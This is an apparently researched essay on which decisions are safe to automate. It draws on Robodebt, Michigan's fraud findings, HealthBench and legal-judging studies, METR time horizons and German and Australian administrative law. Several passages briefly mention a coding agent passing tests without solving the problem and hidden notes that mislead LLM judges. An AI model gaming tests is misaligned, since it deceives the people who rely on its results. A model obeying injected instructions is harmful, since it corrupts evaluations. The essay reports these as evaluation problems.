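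In a letter to Michigan's auditor general, the agency's director, Dale (2023), blamed the 93% error rate on a technology system introduced under a former governor and described a $78 million replacement. Most of the reversals in the 2017 progress report involved averaged wages. A modern system may well be easier to use and correct, but it would make the same false accusations if it also averaged wages over a quarter.

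The reply is correct if "implementation" also covers the choice of target, the quality of the evidence and who has to prove what, but that leaves little of the rule of thumb. An organisation can't infer from an objective criterion that a decision is safe to automate, because it still has to get all of those choices right, and some of them are matters of judgment. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney doubts that better procedures are enough. He thinks the reforms that followed Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm.

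Officials could have made the same mistakes by hand. According to LSJ, the Commission found that they did average income before Robodebt, but "relatively seldom" and usually with the recipient's agreement. The Greens say the automated scheme sent 20,000 debt notices a week at its peak in 2017. The rule was already bad, but automation made it far more harmful by turning an occasional shortcut into a routine method.

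### Did looking objective stop people from checking?

A more serious criticism is that people are less likely to question a calculation that looks objective. The Australian Academy of the Humanities argues that in Robodebt, people's tendency to see computers as "objective" sources of information made it easier to leave recipients to prove the computer wrong. This is commentary, and the Royal Commission's findings support only part of it.

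The best support comes from the department's internal legal advice. According to the extracts from Self-Employed Australia, later advice seems to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. The Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption". Officials had treated averaging as proof of something it didn't measure. It could not prove a debt on its own, let alone the unlawful failure to report income that a penalty required.

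The scheme attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. During that time, several oversight bodies held inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Holmes calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in the preface to the Commission's report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). An impression of objectivity might explain why officials accepted the method at first, but it is a poor explanation for why the government kept using it after tribunals had rejected it.

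The evidence from Michigan is weaker. The agency's reviews establish that a computer made fraud findings without human involvement and that many of those findings lacked adequate evidence, but not that officials skipped the human check because the criterion seemed objective. They could equally well have skipped it to save staff time.

The hospital algorithm offers better evidence, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The obvious check, comparing predicted costs with actual costs, would have shown that the algorithm worked about equally well for Black and white patients. That check would have been rigorous and repeatable, but it would have missed the bias because it relied on cost, the same proxy the algorithm used. Rerunning a benchmark's tests on a patch has the same weakness, since the tests will miss the same faults every time.

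Finding such errors requires comparing the decision with information that the automated system didn't use. That information can be just as objective as the original criterion. Payslips would have exposed Robodebt's false debts, weekly payroll records would have exposed the false fraud findings, and blood tests would have shown needs that weren't reflected in medical bills. For software, METR relied on reviews by maintainers. They were inconsistent, rejecting about a third of the human-written patches their own projects had accepted, but they still found faults that a perfectly repeatable test had missed.

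## Does splitting a judgment into checkable criteria make it safer to automate?

A common remedy for inconsistent judgments, such as those of the software maintainers, is to replace "is this good?" with a list of yes-or-no criteria, judge each one separately and add up the points. If this works, an organisation could turn one subjective judgment into many objective ones and automate those. Structured professional judgment also starts from a list of factors, but there a person makes the final decision, whereas here the total determines it.

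### Scoring a medical answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores chatbots' medical answers in this way. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each one. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of the criteria. An answer gains 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose". A language model, GPT-4.1, checks the answer against one criterion at a time. The score is the sum of the points for every criterion the answer meets, including penalties, divided by the total positive points available.

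Suppose a patient asks what to do after missing a dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The criteria in this rubric are invented, except for the last, which comes from HealthBench.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take the missed dose if it is still the same day | +7 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to tell the clinic | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 | No | Yes |
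| Asks whether the patient has missed other doses | +3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a double dose after a missed one | −8 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 12/20 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |

A safe but incomplete answer can get the same score as a thorough one that includes dangerous advice for the patient, because the extra detail offsets the penalty for that advice.

One way to avoid this problem is to report the penalties separately. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, but that score is a poor measure of danger. Where a rubric named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries made that claim.

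### How far physicians agree on the criteria

OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met 34 general criteria that recur across conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Two physicians judged nearly every case, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, so much of their agreement could be chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4, though this is a rough figure because it pools all the criteria. The median kappa for psychiatric diagnoses in the DSM-5 trials was higher, at 0.46.

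GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, though that is not a very demanding standard. On a sample of 3,000 cases, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 against the physicians and 0.681 for the physicians against one another. Macro-F1, the usual measure here, gives equal weight to accuracy on "met" and "not met" so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate.

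These figures may understate agreement on narrower criteria. Most of the 34 general criteria concern what a good answer should do, and OpenAI's check did not cover conversation-specific criteria like the one about antibiotics. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used about eight criteria per answer, and its physicians agreed much more, with an average kappa of 0.81. An automated grader reached 0.86 against their majority verdict. But individual physicians' kappas were only 0.48 to 0.69 on criteria about how an answer applied the evidence.

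Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of disagreement. Differences in how strict physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out information, but in only 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. However, the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

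Borderline answers are also hard to grade. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians graded Chinese medical answers, and the hard cases were often plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Even a seemingly factual criterion like "Does the answer say when to go to hospital?" requires a grader to decide whether a hint counts.

### Errors that no criterion covers

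A rubric can also be easy to apply but leave out what matters. To test this, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took a model's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had a second model insert one clinical error at a time, producing 1,921 pairs of answers that differed only in the error. They scored both versions with the HealthBench rubric.

The most common result was a tie. Counting ties as half, the original answer beat the damaged one 59.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if scores were unrelated to the error. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors, and in 80% of their verdicts they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They reached that verdict every time for wrong doses, yet dosage errors were among those the rubrics detected worst. A physician writing a rubric can require an answer to recommend the right drug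 but can't list every wrong dose that a model might give.

Specific criteria do help when they name the relevant fact. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one false, Farrow and colleagues compared a rubric of 12 general criteria, such as medical accuracy, with rubrics of almost 30 criteria that mostly named particular facts. The table shows how often each judge scored the correct answer higher, again counting ties as half.

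| Judge | General criteria | Specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (small) | 58% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 83% |

The weaker model gained far more, probably because the rubric supplied knowledge it lacked, as a reference answer does for judges of mathematics. But the comparison is biased in favor of specific rubrics, because the model that wrote them had been given the research summaries behind the correct answers.

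To catch errors nobody had anticipated, the researchers tried a program that searches for evidence on each claim in an answer. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, it flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so it's unclear how many of the flags were false alarms.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

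If a rubric leaves out part of what makes work good, experts might judge better without one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause. Claude Opus 4.6 produced three versions of the work for each task, with instructions to make one excellent, one good and one intermediate. For some tasks, a lawyer scored all three versions with a rubric written by legal experts. For others, the lawyer saw the versions in pairs and picked the better one in each pair. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

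| | Rubric | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| How often the intended better version came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation of the pooled ranking with the intended one | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations make the gap look larger than it is for any one lawyer. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling raises accuracy much less for a method that is right only 54% of the time.

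The lawyers may also have been rewarding length. The better version was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore generated new versions of the weaker work that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs. They chose the excellent version 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the excellent versions' original advantage over chance was associated with length. Preferring longer work isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer memo may cover more of the exceptions a client needs to know about. The new versions may also have been better in other ways.

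*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, raises the further objection that the instructions made each version better or worse in every respect at once, which suits grading by overall impression. Real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to capture those differences.

The experiment by Yang and colleagues counts against the idea that splitting a judgment makes it easier to automate, though it doesn't establish that lawyers should abandon rubrics. All eight language models tested recovered the intended order better by comparing pairs than by applying the rubric. GPT-5.4's rankings also matched the lawyers' more closely when it compared pairs, with a correlation of 0.375 compared with 0.200 for the rubric. Even the lawyers agreed only moderately with one another on rubric scores, at 0.442.

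One reason may be that the criteria recorded whether something was present, not how well the writer did it. When Yang and colleagues compared versions of different quality on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

### Why the facts don't add up to the rule

Even if a list of criteria covers everything in a rule, the combined result can differ from the judgment it replaces. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

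The researchers showed 2,000 images or comments per rule to online workers. One group saw no rule and only answered whether each of the three features was present. If a worker said yes to any of them, the researchers counted a violation. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people from each group judged each item.

The factual answers produced more violations under all four rules, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals.

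Part of the gap could come from how the rule combines the answers. Suppose a meal is borderline on all three features, and 10% of people say yes to each, independently. Then 27% of people will say yes at least once. The method will count each of them as finding a violation, though few might find one if they judged the whole meal.

That can't be the full explanation, because for 11 of the 12 features, fewer people said that the feature was even present when they were judging a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Saying that a skirt breaks the dress code accuses its wearer, while calling it short only describes it. Vagueness alone wouldn't produce the gap, since "short" is equally vague for both groups. Telling the first group what setting the judgment was for didn't remove the gap either.

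The gap also appeared in trained models. Those trained on the factual answers predicted people's direct judgments less accurately than those trained on direct judgments, and they wrongly flagged more items. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

Whether the harsher verdicts are wrong depends on what the rule is for. A landlord might want the code for dogs applied strictly. The features were also vague, and the two groups would probably have differed less over a limit of 20 kilograms than over the word "large". But an organisation that wants a machine to reproduce its staff's decisions can't assume that a checklist of facts will do so.

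### Essay scoring and features that can be faked

Automated essay scoring has used countable features in place of an overall judgment since the 1960s, when the psychologist Ellis Page built a program that predicted an essay's mark from features such as its length and number of commas. The program's marks agreed with human graders' about as well as the graders agreed with one another, and developers of later commercial systems reported similar results.

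That agreement came from essays by people who were trying to write well. In 2001 the testing organisation ETS invited experts to fool its e-rater system, and one earned the top mark by repeating the same few paragraphs dozens of times. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical but meaningless essays, which earned high marks from commercial scoring software. When students write sincerely, long essays with rare words tend to be better, but a writer who knows what the software measures can include those features without making an argument, just as a coding agent can pass the tests without solving the problem.

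A language model that reads an essay for its meaning should be harder to fool with nonsense, but hidden instructions can still mislead it, as they misled some judges on JudgeBench. *SoK* reports that such attacks had an average success rate of 56.9% against graders that used rubrics.

### Who chooses and weights the criteria?

The clearest benefit of a checklist is that it lets people find where the grader goes wrong. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every item was known. The model was wrong on 4.72% of items, nearly always by giving undeserved credit. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from the answers and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for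 25 of its 85 errors, a pattern that a single overall mark would have hidden. Rewriting those five items might remove many of the errors.

A model with a low error rate on single items can have a higher one on the final decision. With a pass mark of six out of ten, the model made the wrong pass-or-fail decision on 10% of the answers, about twice its error rate per item.

A checklist can also make decisions more consistent, because it applies the same questions and weights to every case. But somebody has to choose those weights. If the penalty for recommending a double dose of warfarin were 10 points instead of 8, Answer B would score 50% and rank below Answer A, while at 6 points it would score 70% and rank above. Medical facts don't determine how much thoroughness should offset one dangerous sentence, and physicians could reasonably disagree about it.

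The subjective part of the judgment has therefore moved from the individual case to the design of the rubric. Designers can debate the weights openly, and anyone affected can see them and object, but a bad choice affects every case instead of one. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend testing a model on direct judgments from the setting where people will use it. For a checklist, that means having people judge a sample of whole cases without it and comparing their verdicts with the checklist's totals.

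## Which features of a task predict failure better?

A rubric made up entirely of checkable items can still miss a wrong dose, and Robodebt raised false debts under a criterion that anyone with the payslips could have applied correctly. If objectivity is a poor guide to which tasks machines get wrong, another feature of the task may predict failure better, and psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists have proposed several. To use such a predictor, an organisation must be able to assess the feature before it relies on the system. It also needs to know what kind of failure to expect.

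### Regular environments and quick feedback

The oldest proposed answer comes from research on human experts. Kahneman had studied the errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied people such as firefighters, whose snap judgments were often excellent. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) to work out why their findings differed. They argue that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities.

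They describe medicine and firefighting as fairly regular environments, and the future price of a single share as close to unpredictable. Learning the regularities takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. An anaesthetist sees within minutes how a patient responds to a dose, but a parole board waits years for feedback and never finds out how the prisoners it refused to release would have behaved.

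This explains much of what Meehl and his successors found. Jason Collins observes in *Expertise* that most fields where simple formulas beat experts lacked either regularity or good feedback. Recruiters and admissions officers, for example, typically don't see how their choices turn out. Weather forecasters usually find out by the next day whether they were right, and on the four weather tasks in Kaufmann and Wittmann's review, they did as well as formulas built from their own judgments.

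However, the theory is about people, and only part of it applies to machines. A formula needs a regular environment as much as an expert does, because otherwise it has nothing to learn, but it doesn't need quick feedback. Burgess built his parole count from old files, so it didn't matter that the results had taken years to arrive. Slow feedback is a reason to distrust the expert and, if records exist, may be a reason to prefer the formula. A machine that learns from experts' opinions instead of outcomes is an exception, because it will copy judgments that nobody corrected.

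Fast feedback doesn't help when the environment is irregular. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. A day trader, for example, gets a result every few minutes, but those results are mostly due to luck.

The psychologist James Shanteau had already drawn up a longer list of relevant features in *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992). He argued that researchers disagreed about how well experts perform because they had studied different fields. Those who found poor performance had mostly looked at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who found good performance had looked at static ones, such as physics. He listed ten features that favour good performance, including tasks that repeat, problems that break down into parts, and decisions about things rather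 than people's behaviour.

Two of the ten features are close to objectivity: whether objective analysis is available, and whether experts agree about what they are looking at. But the features tend to occur together. Physics has most of them and clinical psychology has few, so comparing the two fields can't separate the effect of objectivity from the effects of the other features.

Propositional logic has nearly every feature on the list. The problems are static and repetitive, they break down into steps, and anyone trained in logic can check the answer. Yet GPT-4o judged the soundness of logical arguments badly. A particular model may therefore lack a skill even when the environment is favourable for learning it.

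### Outcomes that are hard to predict

Some outcomes may be hard to predict for anyone, whatever the method. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested this with data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed thousands of American children from birth. They challenged researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15:

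- the child's school grades
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- the household's material hardship
- whether the household had been evicted
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the main caregiver had joined a job-training programme

The 160 teams had almost 13,000 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years up to age nine. They also had the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, and had to predict the outcomes for others. The organisers scored each set of predictions as follows:

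R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from predicting the average for every family)

A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and a score of 0 means they were no better than predicting the average for every family. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

These are small improvements. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.70 points, an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error from 0.70 to 0.63. If 6% of families are evicted, predicting 6% for every family gives a Brier score of 0.0564, and an R² of 0.05 lowers it to 0.0536.

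Salganik and colleagues found that a simple benchmark model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. They also found that, within each outcome, the size of the error depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the technique they used, so a better algorithm would probably not have helped much.

Having an objective outcome didn't make prediction easier either. Whether a family was evicted or a caregiver lost a job is a matter of fact, but these events were about as hard to predict as grit, which researchers measure by asking people how well statements about perseverance describe them.

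Salganik and colleagues claim only that there are practical limits to prediction in some settings. The outcomes may not be inherently unpredictable, because a few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning and the surveys may have missed whatever mattered most. Low predictability does more harm in some uses than in others. A car insurer can't tell which drivers will crash next year, but it can still set premiums that cover the total cost. A court that detains one person on an equally weak forecast may detain someone who would have done nothing wrong.

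High predictability is no guarantee of a good decision, since a system can accurately predict a poor proxy, as the hospital algorithm did.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) turn these problems into a general objection to predictive optimisation, which is using machine learning to predict an individual's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. One of their examples is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages about such systems, and they argue that the same flaws keep recurring, including weak predictions, poor proxies and training data that doesn't match the people the system will judge. Because these flaws are hard to fix technically, Wang and colleagues would presume any such system illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it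 avoids them.

*Against Predictive Optimization* makes one criticism that would apply even to a very accurate system, because predicting what will happen is different from knowing what to do about it. Suppose a court can phone only one of two defendants to remind them of a hearing. Defendant A has a 60% chance of missing it, which a reminder would lower to 55%. Defendant B has a 40% chance, which a reminder would lower to 10%. A system that ranks people by risk would pick A, but calling B would reduce the risk six times as much. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), who include all four of that paper's authors, develop this distinction between prediction and intervention.

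The main weakness of the default rule is that rejecting a formula often leaves the decision to a person, and research on parole and hiring suggests that people usually predict less accurately. The objection to using a formula is more persuasive where the decision doesn't need a forecast, for example if the court can afford to phone everybody. Either way, the objection has little to do with subjectivity, because reoffending and missed hearings are recorded events.

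### The cost of checking an answer

Even objective criteria vary widely in how hard they are to check. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that this difficulty determines what AI learns to do. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in moments, though solving it may take an hour. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years.

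His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The reason is that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well, needs something to do the scoring. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is, which he calls "objective truth"
- checking one solution takes seconds
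- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the check follows the real quality of the solution closely
- solutions can be ranked, not only passed or failed

Objectivity is therefore one of five conditions, and Wei defines it as agreement, which people can also reach through a shared convention. The hospital algorithm's data met most of these conditions, since bills are quick to add up and millions are available. But the data failed the fourth condition, because the bills didn't match patients' needs closely enough.

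Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. So researchers may have seen few failures on hard-to-verify tasks because they rarely tested AI on them.

Other results fit his argument better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. LLM judges also improved far more at picking correct answers than at picking preferred ones, although disagreement among the human experts may explain part of that difference.

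METR supplied some of the missing tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured models' time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also added tasks with no automatic check. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation for METR's staff to score. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments.

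The models did worse on these tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But a year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". So how hard a task is to check seems to predict where models lag, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on what they can learn. The evidence is thin, since METR had only a few such tasks.

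In June 2026, METR reported that Claude Mythos 5 had solved some software tasks that no public model it had tested before could solve. On a more open-ended research task, the same model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on, which suggests that models find this part of open-ended work hard. People made similar mistakes when they designed Robodebt and the hospital algorithm.

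The time needed to check a decision still matters after deployment, because it affects how long errors go unnoticed. An organisation can audit 100 decisions in about 17 minutes if each check takes ten seconds. If each check takes two hours, the audit needs 200 hours and may never start. Robodebt showed that even a quick check is useful only if somebody runs it.

Task designers can also make a task easier to check. Wei gives the example of an answer key, which lets anybody mark a hard mathematics problem if only the final answer counts. Answer keys enabled cheap decision models to match the best reasoning judges on JudgeBench. Where checking takes a lot of work, creating a reference or a well-designed test once may therefore help more than moving the whole task to people.

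### What each question demands

A feature of a whole task can't predict which cases within it will go wrong. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict success on single questions. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating one kind of demand that a question makes, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, on a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above.

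A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and people rated a sample to check its ratings. For example, the well-known question of where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models, from very old ones up to OpenAI's o1, and estimated each model's abilities on the same scales. An ability of 4 means the model gets about half of the level-4 questions right. A model with an ability of 4 in logic and 2 in applied science will probably fail a question that demands 1 in logic and 4 in applied science, even though the logic is easy for it.

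For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from these ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They scored the predictions with the AUC, as in the studies of reoffending, but here it compares questions the model got right with questions it got wrong.

| Questions to predict | AUC | Average error in the predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
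| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

The program that used the ratings did well by the standards of the field. Predicting from a model's average score on a benchmark gives every question the same chance of success, so the AUC is 0.5. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions matched the program on familiar tasks, but its AUC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours per model on a specialised chip, while the program took four seconds on a laptop processor.

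Two of the rubrics cover difficulties that are not specific to any skill. One rates how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. The other rates volume. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get a set of ten all right only about 60% of the time, even though the individual sums are no harder.

A cruder predictor is the time a task takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but length made almost no difference between 2 and 30 minutes. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in time.

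Predictions based on the ratings by Zhou and colleagues got worse on new benchmarks, mainly for the reasoning models, which were the strongest in the study and the most like those in use today. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions in the data.

The method also misses failures that the question doesn't cause, such as when a note addressed to the evaluator misleads an LLM judge.

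The results can't show whether subjective questions are harder to predict, because nearly all the questions came from benchmarks with gradable answers. Only about 300 of them required substantial understanding of other minds. Models that reason before answering did better on those questions than models that don't, which surprised Zhou and colleagues. This result suggests that gains from training on mathematics and code may carry over to some social questions, at least when those questions have a right answer.

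### Test cases and real cases

Anyone who relies on a test result assumes that the system will meet cases like those in the test. Statisticians call a difference between the test cases and the later ones distribution shift. The drop in AUC from 0.84 to 0.75 is an example, because the same models were tested on different questions.

The clearest example so far is in marking school mathematics, where Gemini 3 Pro made more than twice as many serious errors on students' answers as on machine-written ones. The problems and the rubric were the same for both, so the objectivity of the criterion can't explain the difference.

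The gap may be much larger in workplaces. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. According to Faisal's account of the calculation, models completed real tasks with 80% success up to a length of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment) and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were about nine hours for OpenAI's models, or 33 times longer, and about six hours for Google's, or 41 times longer.

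Those ratios are rough because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons by extrapolating from the models' scores on a general index. Real tasks also tend to have vague instructions and no automatic check, so the gap reflects both distribution shift and the difficulty of checking. But OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original, more verifiable tasks.

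As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a similar gap appeared when Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of its benchmark index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

New cases don't always cause failure, and Kuncel and colleagues expect hiring formulas to work on them. But a model that has learned thousands of small regularities from its training data can go wrong in more ways than a weighted sum of a few clues. An organisation can measure how often new cases cause errors by testing the system on a sample of its own recent cases.

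### Where subjectivity overlaps

Strictly subjective tasks are the extreme case of tasks that are hard to check, because no amount of checking can settle the answer. They also provide no clear feedback, so experts can't learn from their mistakes and models have only opinions to train on. Difficulty of checking and lack of clear feedback probably explain some of the link between subjectivity and failure, but many objective tasks have these features too. For example, a claim about the long-term effects of a diet is objective, but a machine could judge it wrongly for years before anybody noticed.

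The other predictors have little to do with subjectivity. Evictions can be verified but are hard to predict, and a logic problem may be too hard for a model. Students' answers can differ from the test cases in both essays and equations.

Subjectivity helps show whether an organisation can measure a system's error rate. If a check exists but is expensive, the organisation can pay for it on a sample of cases. If no check exists, it has to choose whose verdicts count as correct, and people with other views can reasonably object. Disagreement between raters is a useful sign that no check exists, though raters also disagree when they are careless or lack information. Subjectivity is therefore a better guide to whether people will dispute the standard than to how often the system will fail to meet it.

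No study has measured all of these features on the same set of tasks, so any ranking of them is provisional.

| Feature of the task | Failure to expect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular environment | Poor forecasts from both experts and machines | Fairly strong for experts, less direct for machines |
| Slow or missing feedback | Overconfident experts, and machines that copy their errors | Fairly strong for experts, weak for machines |
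| Outcome that is hard to predict | Wrong forecasts about individuals, whatever the method | Strong for the life outcomes and suicides studied |
| Answers that are expensive to check | Slower progress in training, and errors that last longer | Moderate, with few tests on hard-to-check tasks |
| Questions that demand more than the model's abilities | Wrong answers to those questions | Strong for benchmark questions, untested on subjective ones |
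| Real cases unlike the test cases | Lower accuracy than the test suggested | Strong that it happens, weak on how large the drop will be |
| No agreed check (subjectivity) | Disputes about the standard, and an error rate that nobody can establish | Follows largely from the definition; mixed as a predictor of errors |

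## How do existing rules decide what may be automated?

Governments mostly regulate automated decisions by one of two tests. The first is whether the law gives the official discretion, meaning a choice between lawful outcomes. This is close to a legal version of the rule of thumb. The second is how much harm the decision could do, whether the criteria are objective or subjective. A Californian health insurance law instead restricts automated refusals.

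### Discretion in German law

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an official decision to be made without a person only if another legal provision permits the automation and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of judgment" (German text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*).

Discretion is an authority's freedom to choose what to do once it knows the facts. Suppose that under a law an authority "may" order the owner of a neglected building to repair it. Even if everyone agrees that the roof is unsafe, the official can order repairs now or give the owner another month. A margin of judgment is the freedom to decide whether the facts meet a standard. Examiners who mark state examinations in Germany have one, because the courts check whether they followed the rules but mostly leave the mark to them.

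Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows broadcasters to issue fee notices automatically, but only where there is no discretion or margin of judgment. The broadcasting fee is a typical decision that meets both conditions, since German households pay a flat amount.

The legal limit on automation doesn't quite match the distinction between objective and subjective criteria. German authorities can ban a trader for being "unreliable", a word that competent people could apply differently. But the courts decide for themselves whether a trader was unreliable, so the authority has no margin of judgment on that point, and section 35a would not stop a legislature from automating that assessment. The section does rule out automating discretionary decisions, even where officials follow the same detailed guideline in nearly every case. Some German legal scholars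 think this is too strict and would let a machine apply the guideline unless the case might have special circumstances.

German tax law sorts individual cases, rather than whole types of decision, into those that may be automated and those that need a person. The tax office can assess a return automatically unless there is a reason for an official to look at it, and taxpayers can give such a reason by describing anything unusual in a free-text field. If the office uses software to pick out risky returns, it must also send a random selection to officials, which can reveal errors the software would not have flagged.

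### Australian guidance after Robodebt

Australia has had similar guidance since 2004. That year the Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, recommended that computers generally make decisions by themselves only where no discretion is involved. Where discretion is involved, they could assist an official. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, later published a guide to a wider range of systems. According to Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, the guide covers systems ranging from software that calculates a payment by a statutory formula to tools that "predict and deliberate", including machine learning.

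A discretion test would not have caught Robodebt's main fault, since working out a benefit debt from someone's income involves no discretion. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, but progress has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) describes a consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and drew over 40 submissions. Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government listed the framework among its AI safety priorities.

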